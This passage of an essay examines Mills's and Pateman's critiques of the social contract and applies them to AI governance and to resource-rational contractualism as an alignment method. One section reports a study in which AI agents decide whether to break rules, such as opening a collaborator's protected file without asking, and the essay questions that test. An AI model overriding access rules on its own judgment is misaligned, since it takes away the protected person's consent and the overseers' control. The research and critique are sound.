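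In 2024 the sociologist McGoey, in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology*, objected to the concept because it groups together white people with very different amounts of power. She contrasts Donna Mae, a 74-year-old bartender and cleaner in Florida who cannot live on her social security, with Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, who in her view used a bestselling memoir to obscure his part in the torture of prisoners. Saying that both cannot understand a world they have made is misleading, because Donna Mae made very little of it. McGoey also thinks the concept draws attention away from racism among non-white groups and flatters whites by implying that they have an almost superhuman capacity for calculation.

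Mills had allowed for white dissenters and denied that white ignorance is uniform. McGoey acknowledges this but says the phrase "white ignorance" obscures his qualifications, especially when other people use it. Her main example is a 2021 article by Trip Glazer and Nabina Liebow. They cite a survey in which white Americans thought the average black family had 80 per cent of the wealth of the average white family, when the true figure was 7 per cent, and call this white ignorance. McGoey replies that Mills expressly excluded ignorance of the country's income distribution, because race does not cause it. Her example is weaker than she thinks, because ignorance of how income is spread across the whole population, which Mills excluded, is different from ignorance of the gap between black and white families.

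The objection about Donna Mae largely does not apply to Habgood-Coote, because he uses "white ignorance" to mean a social system, not a defect in each white person. But Mills's condition that race must help to explain the ignorance also applies to search engines. Noble traces many of the pornographic results to advertising, and an advertiser may only want clicks. The hair results do meet the condition, because two searches that differed by one prefix sorted women by race. The French results for "black girls" are harder to judge without a matching search for white girls.

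### Ideal theory as ideology

Mills thought that political philosophers suffered from white ignorance too. Rawls practised ideal theory, working out principles for a well-ordered society whose members comply with just rules and leaving the correction of actual injustice for later. In *The Racial Contract*, Mills complains that *A Theory of Justice* contains no reference to American slavery and its legacy. In a 2005 essay, he went further and called ideal theory an ideology, a way of thinking that serves dominant groups by hiding their dominance.

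Mills's argument uses a distinction from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. A theory abstracts when it leaves something out, as a road map leaves out trees, and it idealises when it puts in something false, as a map would if it showed a winding road as straight. Every theory abstracts, but Mills objects that ideal theorists also idealise, for instance when they treat the family as just or write as if women and non-whites had always counted as equals. He thought that pretending such things obviously could not serve the interests of the people concerned.

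Táíwò (2022), in *Uncommon Features*, replies that the fault Mills finds in ideal theory lies in the inferences people draw from it. An ideal theory is a model, and it yields claims about the world only when somebody draws a conclusion from it. A reader who concludes that race is unimportant because a model of justice leaves it out has made a bad inference. Models can be useful even when they are unrealistic. Physicists predict the large-scale flow of real fluids with a model in which particles move on a hexagonal grid, though real molecules do not move that way.

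Táíwò takes part of this reply from the philosopher Leif Hancox-Li, who discussed Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor's model of collaboration. In their model, people from a majority and a minority repeatedly divide the rewards of joint work and copy whatever has worked best. Majority players come to demand more from minority players, who then prefer to work with one another or not at all. This fits evidence that women in several academic fields prefer to collaborate with women. But because the players learn only from this game, the model omits what actual women have learned about gender since childhood. Hancox-Li argues that if such an omission counts as a falsehood, every model in social science contains falsehoods of the same kind.

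Táíwò also takes a counterexample from the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who proposed a democracy without parties in which representatives reach decisions by consensus. Wiredu drew mainly on the history of the Ashanti but offered the proposal to a whole continent, so he had to set aside the particular conflicts of each country. This abstraction helped him respond to the damage done by colonial rule. Táíwò suggests that philosophers may neglect racism because the profession selects people who are unlikely to study oppression. Their preference for ideal theory would then be another result of that selection, not the cause of the neglect.

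If Wiredu's work counts as ideal theory, it is a counterexample to the claim that ideal theory always serves the powerful. But Mills's complaint about how philosophers have used Rawls still holds. Rawls defended ideal theory by saying it would help with actual injustice, and Mills observes that forty years and thousands of articles later, philosophers had barely applied it to race. Mills also objects that Rawls asks readers to think of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. If Rawls meant actual societies, as Mills believes, he was describing the world, and Táíwò's distinction can't be used to defend him.

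Another way to reply to Mills is to accept much of his history but question what follows from it. *Racial assumptions in western political philosophy*, a 2025 blog post, quotes the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who wrote in 2013 that Mills had offered no principles of racial justice of his own and had not shown that Rawls's were wrong. Rawls did condemn racial hierarchy, and in a later book he called status fixed by birth, gender or race "particularly odious". Shelby's challenge is the more serious one, because a critic of racial domination needs a standard for what would put it right. Mills's fullest attempt to supply one was the domination contract.

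### The domination contract and the revised veil

Mills found a precedent in Rousseau. Seven years before *The Social Contract*, Rousseau told a different story, in which the rich fear for their property and persuade the poor to accept laws by promising peace and justice for all. The laws make the inequality permanent. Mills regards this as a class contract, alongside the sexual and racial contracts. He calls any contract by which one group subordinates another a domination contract.

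Such a contract begins from a society that is already unjust, and its main actors are groups. Readers are supposed to condemn it and ask how to undo it. Mills thinks it still belongs to contract theory because it keeps the two ideas in the tradition he considers sound: that human beings create their political institutions and that they are moral equals. He thinks mainstream theorists went wrong by adding that everyone had an equal part in creating those institutions. In *Contract and Domination*, Mills also combines race and sex. White women and non-white men become "subcontractors" with some of the privileges of white men, and only non-white women have no share in the contract.

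Mills then revises Rawls's veil of ignorance. Okin had already argued that people behind the veil, who do not know their own sex, should know how societies treat women. Mills extends this to race. The people in his version do not know their own race, but they do know that every society they can choose descends from a white-supremacist state. Mills argues that self-interest would lead them to choose a society that has paid reparations to black Americans, since any of them might turn out to be black in one that still favours whites.

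Self-interest probably would not lead choosers who do not know who they are to support reparations. Choosers who fear ending up poor have reason to want help for all poor people, whatever their race or the cause of their poverty. Harsanyi's choosers, who try to raise average well-being, would probably agree, because an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. But reparations repay people for what others took from them or their ancestors, and the choosers cannot know whether anyone owes them anything.

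Mills has a partial answer, because black people in such a society face harms that poor white people do not, such as discrimination by estate agents. Choosers would therefore want measures against racial disadvantage as well as poverty. The claim to compensation still needs a moral argument from outside the veil. Mills supplies one when he says it is unjust for whites to benefit from racial exploitation, but that argument does not depend on the choosers.

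### Keeping contract or giving it up

This is close to Pateman's main objection. In the dialogue with Mills, she asks why anyone should discuss social justice in terms of contract. She argues that people can reach free agreements in other ways and that the word "contract" brings assumptions that are hard to remove. In the classic stories, the people who make the original contract hand over self-government to one or a few rulers. In the simpler model, two self-interested individuals agree only if each gains enough. Pateman accepts that contracts have a place in commerce, but she sees private property and contract spreading into almost everything. She thinks theorists who treat contract as the image of a free society make it harder to imagine other kinds of freedom.

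Mills replies, much as Anderson did, that this describes contractarians such as Hobbes and Gauthier but not contractualists. He also has a tactical reason for keeping the idea of contract. Philosophers already respect Rawls's framework, so an argument about race made in its terms may reach people who would never read radical theory. Mills answers those who distrust liberal values by saying that the problem with equality before the law or freedom of expression was always that so few people had them.

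Mills has the stronger logical case for keeping the idea of contract. But he concedes that even Rawls could do without it, and that he himself finds it helpful rather than necessary. Whether to keep it therefore depends on its effect on readers, and Pateman's worry about the word's associations is fair.

Lee traces the dispute to a difference in politics. He places Mills with progressive liberalism and Pateman with participatory democracy, in which people govern themselves as directly as they can. From her standpoint, better information cannot fix the weakness in the revised veil, because Mills decides which facts the choosers will know, and the people whose history he describes need not take part in the decision.

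Pateman's own account of race in the joint book shows how much can depend on that description. She argues that Europeans in North America and Australia treated the land as *terra nullius*, uncultivated territory without property or government, and founded new states as if they were leaving a state of nature. She calls this the settler contract. Native peoples had no part in it, although it governed their lives and land. *Terra nullius* remained part of Australian law until 1992. The courts have since accepted that Native peoples were there first and may hold title to land, but they have refused to reconsider the question of sovereignty. Mills's choosers decide what a state such as the US should do for its black citizens. The settler contract raises the earlier question of how that state acquired the right to rule Native peoples, which reparations within the state would not answer.

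## The critiques applied to AI governance and alignment

Pateman and Mills wrote about states, marriages and colonies, so their arguments need some adapting before they can be used against proposals about AI. Writers on AI appear to use Pateman explicitly only rarely and briefly. They draw on Mills more often, mainly for his attack on ideal theory.

### Who is party to the new settlement

Sam Altman had suggested that AI would require some change to the social contract. Vijay K. Tiwari and Kaif Siddiqui, two legal scholars in India, cited Pateman and Mills against him in an article for The Wire, an Indian news site, soon after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 appeared in early 2025. They draw on Mills to argue that the classical theories leave white supremacy unnamed, and on Pateman to argue that the contract creates domination along with freedom. They add that Rawls left out disabled people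 and that colonial rule spread these theories as if they were universal truths. They conclude that technology billionaires must not write a new contract that excludes most of humanity.

Tiwari and Siddiqui also expect AI to reproduce the prejudices of the place where it is built. An American system would carry racial bias, and an Indian one would carry the biases of caste Hindus for as long as caste persists. Replacing an American company with a national one would therefore not solve the problem.

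Their step from the classical theories to Altman is weak. Altman was talking about a settlement over work and income, and a government can tax AI companies and share out the proceeds without accepting Locke's view of wives. But Pateman and Mills also ask who the parties to an agreement are, and that question applies to a welfare settlement. In the New Deal, which Altman takes as a model, the Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm and domestic workers, and so excluded a large share of black workers and many working women. Congress brought most of these workers in during the 1950s.

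The wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in 2026 raises the same question, since it would pay citizens. An American fund of this kind would pay nothing to people in India or Kenya who label the data that AI companies use. Tiwari and Siddiqui wrote before that proposal and don't discuss any benefit scheme, but their worry about people at the "periphery" applies more strongly to the fund than to Altman's choice of words. Pateman's work on basic income suggests also asking whether the money goes to each adult or to a household, because a wife gains the power to leave only if she receives the payment herself.

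### Adding the critiques to a hybrid contract

Chung and Schiff begin with the same suggestion by Altman but develop a standard for governments that use AI. They find that current practice falls short under all five theories they consider: those of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and the libertarian Robert Nozick, who thought the state should do little more than protect property and enforce voluntary agreements. They think no single theory is enough, so they take one requirement from each.

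Chung and Schiff take from Hobbes the rule that some named authority must be legally accountable for every AI system in public governance. They turn Locke's concern for rights into a requirement that officials can reverse decisions affecting those rights. Citizens' assemblies and design workshops would give people a share in writing the rules, as Rousseau wanted. To satisfy Rawls, governments would test systems for unequal effects on different groups and correct any they find. Chung and Schiff's version of Nozick's objection to coercion would require that people applying for credit or a job keep a practical alternative to the AI system.

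Chung and Schiff cite Mills for the point that opaque systems can perpetuate old disadvantages. A credit-scoring system, for example, may apply one procedure to everybody and still give lower ratings to groups that have suffered discrimination. Chung and Schiff leave most of the feminist and postcolonial criticism to future research, which they say should supplement the canonical theories. They cite Pateman's 2015 encyclopedia entry "Sexual Contract" for the point that Rousseau's kind of participation is difficult to achieve in large, technological societies, a subject Pateman had written about in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). They do not discuss the sexual contract, which is a different argument.

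Even if Pateman is right, part of her critique can supplement social-contract thinking about AI. The classic theorists excluded women, but a modern government can include them and still require accountable officials and reversible decisions. The duty to name an accountable official does not depend on Hobbes's account of the family, and reversible decisions are as useful to women as to men. Feminist researchers would then check whether each requirement works in practice. For instance, a citizens' assembly that meets on weekday evenings will hear less from people with small children.

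Pateman's attack on property in the person is harder to add, because it challenges consent as a test of legitimacy. Relying on that test, Nozick accepted even what she calls the civil slave contract. Chung and Schiff do not go nearly so far, but they suggest "dynamic consent protocols" that would let people opt in or out of particular uses of their data over a system's life. Pateman would ask what the company may do to people once they have opted in.

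The comparison with employment is imperfect because a company can copy and use a person's data without that person being present, whereas an employer needs the worker to turn up. The comparison fits better where the system gives orders. A courier who agrees to let software set her route and hours has accepted continuing commands, and her right to leave does not show that the commands are legitimate. Chung and Schiff make a related argument that tacit consent means little if refusing an automated welfare decision would leave someone destitute. But they object to the lack of an alternative, while Pateman would object to the right to command even if an alternative existed.

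### An AI that estimates what people would agree to

A contract can also guide an AI system's own decisions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should approximate what the people affected by a decision would agree to. Ideally, those people would negotiate with perfect information and unlimited time. Since this is rarely possible, the AI would choose among less demanding methods. It could simulate the negotiation from a model of what each person wants, work out what would happen if everybody acted the same way, or follow a rule that stands in for earlier agreements. Sometimes it would have to ask the people themselves.

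The system would choose the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the effort it requires, including the effort of consulting people. It would therefore follow rules in familiar cases and reason at greater length when a case was unusual or the stakes were high. "Resource-rational" refers to this economy of effort.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models. Their main test had 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide whether to break a rule, such as by opening a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it could not contact. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protected. In the 120 easy cases, it would benefit only the rule-breaker, and only slightly. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect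 on both but used the most computation. Models told to first choose between the two methods fell in between, and the smallest model gained the most from this instruction.

The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, based on the agreement they thought the parties would reach. The test therefore shows that models can follow the method, but not that the resulting agreements are fair. In the hard cases, the AI has to judge that an absent person would give up a protection. This hypothetical consent has practical consequences, and Hobbes's willingness to count conquest as consent is a reason for caution.

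A simulation also needs information about the people in it. Levine and colleagues suggest that simpler versions could fill gaps with "reasonable priors", or background assumptions. Mills's concept of white ignorance implies that such assumptions will be least reliable about the people whom the available record misrepresents, as it did in the searches for "black girls". Consulting those people may also take more resources, which would make a system that tries to save resources more likely to guess. Neither Mills nor Levine and colleagues considered this case. An AI that simulates a bargain between its user and the company that owns it might also favour the company.

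### How past subordination enters the bargain

Levine and colleagues argue that contractualism avoids domination because no party imposes its view on the others. They also require agreements to be free of deception, manipulation and coercion. But they measure each person's gain against what that person would have without cooperation. Their formal version uses the Nash bargaining solution (1950), which selects the arrangement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains.

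A small example, not taken from the paper, shows the effect. Two people can produce 100 units together if they agree how to divide them, and each additional unit is worth the same to a person however many she already has. Each person's fallback is what she would have without an agreement. If the fallbacks are *a* and *b*, and the first person receives *x*, the product of the gains is (*x* − *a*)(100 − *x* − *b*). This is largest when *x* = (100 + *a* − *b*)/2, so each person receives her fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted from the 100 units.

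| First person's fallback | Second person's fallback | Division of the 100 units | Gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 / 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 / 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 / 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 50 / 50 | 30 |

Suppose the first person has a fallback of 40 and the second has none because the law used to stop people like the second from owning property, as coverture stopped wives. The Nash solution then gives the first person 70 units. Nobody has lied or made a threat, and both gain 30, but the old injustice has determined the division. An equal split would give gains of 10 and 50, whose product is 500 rather than 900, so an AI that followed the formula would reject it.

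The last two rows show how a basic income could change the division. If the second person receives 20 units unconditionally from outside, the division moves to 60/40. If the first person pays for it, the division becomes equal. This effect is close to Pateman's reason for wanting a basic income, but the formula leaves out Pateman's complaint about civil subordination, because the second person's 50 units might be her wages for doing whatever the first person tells her.

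The proposal for AI builds on a theory of human moral thinking that Levine, Chater and colleagues present in *Resource-rational contractualism*. They state that people with poor alternatives will get less, and they concede that the theory has trouble with a worker who accepts very low pay and bad conditions because he has no better option. Both sides gain, but many people still think the arrangement is wrong.

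They suggest that people may bargain over general rules instead of individual cases. Someone who expects to be sometimes the stronger party and sometimes the weaker has a reason to accept equal rules. But in Mills's history of slavery and colonial rule, the same group had the advantage in almost every dealing and could expect to keep it, so bargaining over general rules would not have given its members a reason to accept equal ones.

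Studies of what people consider fair give mixed support to the bargaining theory. *Hard bargains and even splits* reports the judgments of 6,304 people in nine countries about the morally best way to divide a fixed amount. Participants thought it right to favour the side with more bargaining power when the division required agreement, but they favoured equality or the disadvantaged when one party made a donation and existing inequality gave nobody any leverage. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe found that over 80 per cent of participants considered the Nash outcome immoral in one of two scenarios, and a plurality did in the other.

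These findings may be compatible, since people could judge different bargains differently, but they make it risky to treat the Nash solution as a general summary of human ideas about fairness. Even if everyone accepted that solution, Mills would not take this as proof that it was just, because his racial contract includes an agreement to see an unjust order as fair.

### Impartial choosers and ideal theory

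Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, attribute the problem to conflating contractarianism with contractualism. They argue that strategic self-interest cannot explain moral judgments about unequal parties without principles of fairness. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that they use "contractualist" for both traditions, but the distinction matters in the example above because a contractarian has to accept the 70/30 division, while a contractualist can ask why the second person should accept it.

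In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin propose a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. They think it could identify principles for alignment and guide an AI's own moral reasoning. Both also co-wrote the original proposal for AI, so the revision comes from supporters of the project. Impartial deliberators would not let the first person's 40 units count in her favour. Participants in the veil-of-ignorance experiments moved in this direction when they prioritised the worst-off, a rule that a passage in Nautilus links to "a feminist point of view".

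Impartiality becomes a problem if it also hides how the fallbacks arose. Deliberators who know only that one person has 40 units and the other has none cannot tell whether the first saved them or took them from the second. They may divide the new 100 units equally and leave any theft uncorrected. Mills makes this objection to ideal theory, and two papers applied it to AI ethics in 2020.

Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argued that research on fair machine learning often imitates ideal theory. A researcher describes a just world by some measure, such as equal approval rates for different groups, and then adjusts the algorithm to bring its results closer to that world. This method does little to explain why the groups differ or to establish who should address the difference. The adjustment can also do harm. For example, a bank that equalises its approval rates may lend to people who cannot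 repay because earlier discrimination left them without savings. Daniel Estrada took up Mills's stronger claim that ideal theory is an ideology, and examined the structures and methods that attract AI ethics researchers to it.

Pattison replied in 2025 that current alignment practice is already non-ideal. This is partly true, since companies train models with people's ratings, written principles and fixes for particular failures, without waiting for an agreed theory of a just society. But the practice may not be non-ideal in Mills's sense. Mills wanted theorists to begin with the facts of oppression and ask what would correct them, and a company that fixes whatever its testers notice may never do this.

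In resource-rational contractualism, the negotiators are perfectly rational and well informed, but they keep their existing, unequal bargaining power. Gabriel and Franklin's version can remove that power, but it would then need something like Mills's revised veil, behind which the choosers are impartial but know their society's history. Lee's objection to that veil would apply here too, since somebody would have to choose which history to give the AI.

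### People outside the bargain

The Nash product includes only the people someone has listed as affected, so the choice of parties can matter more than the formula. If two companies both profit by moving a cost onto a third party, a system that leaves out the third party will count only gains. A system that includes her and rules out any arrangement that makes a party worse off will reject the deal.

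Levine, Chater and colleagues raise this problem themselves when they ask, "Who is in on the bargain?" They wonder whether children should have a say in who picks them up, and whether other countries should have a say in a state's carbon emissions policy. They leave the answer to future work, but suggest that concern for one's own infants, who have almost no bargaining power, probably comes from evolution rather than agreement. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that they understate the difficulty, because people also make moral judgments about animals and future generations that the theory cannot easily explain.

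Two other commentaries have titles that suggest Mills's subject but are about something else. The hierarchy in Kardos's *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* is an order among ways of making decisions. Stanford and Poulin's *The difference between street parking and slavery* argues that people experience moral norms as imposed from outside, not as terms they are free to change. The abstracts of these three commentaries don't mention Pateman or Mills, and neither do those by Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, Malter and Metcalfe, or Gabriel and Franklin.

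Lloyd's cases also differ from Pateman's and Mills's because animals and unborn people cannot negotiate, so somebody has to represent them. Pateman and Mills wrote about people who could have spoken for themselves, but whom others kept out of the contract or admitted on fixed terms. An AI that simulates these people's views does not remedy their exclusion, even if it predicts them correctly.

### Rewriting the terms

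Some feminist work on technology keeps the contract but changes who writes it. Bogdana Rakova, Renee Shelby and Megan Ma proposed the "Terms-we-Serve-with" in 2023 as an alternative to ordinary terms of service, which a company drafts alone and users accept. Under their framework, the people an AI system affects would help write the agreement, and they could refuse uses they object to and contest the system's results. The company would have to disclose and acknowledge algorithmic harms as part of repairing them.

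Ordinary terms of service resemble the marriage contract that Pateman described because one party consents to conditions she had no part in setting. The resemblance is limited, since closing an account is easier than leaving a marriage was for a nineteenth-century wife. But it helps show what the new framework would change by letting people negotiate the conditions themselves, which neither a simulated bargain nor a better-informed veil of ignorance allows.

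Mills could welcome this as a use of contract against domination. Pateman would probably like the participation more than the contract, and would ask who gives the orders between negotiations. If the company still runs the system and can change it at will, users have gained a say over the terms but remain under the company's direction. Their right to refuse also means little when an employer or a welfare office requires them to use the system. A stronger version would let them stop a harmful use during a dispute without losing their jobs or benefits.
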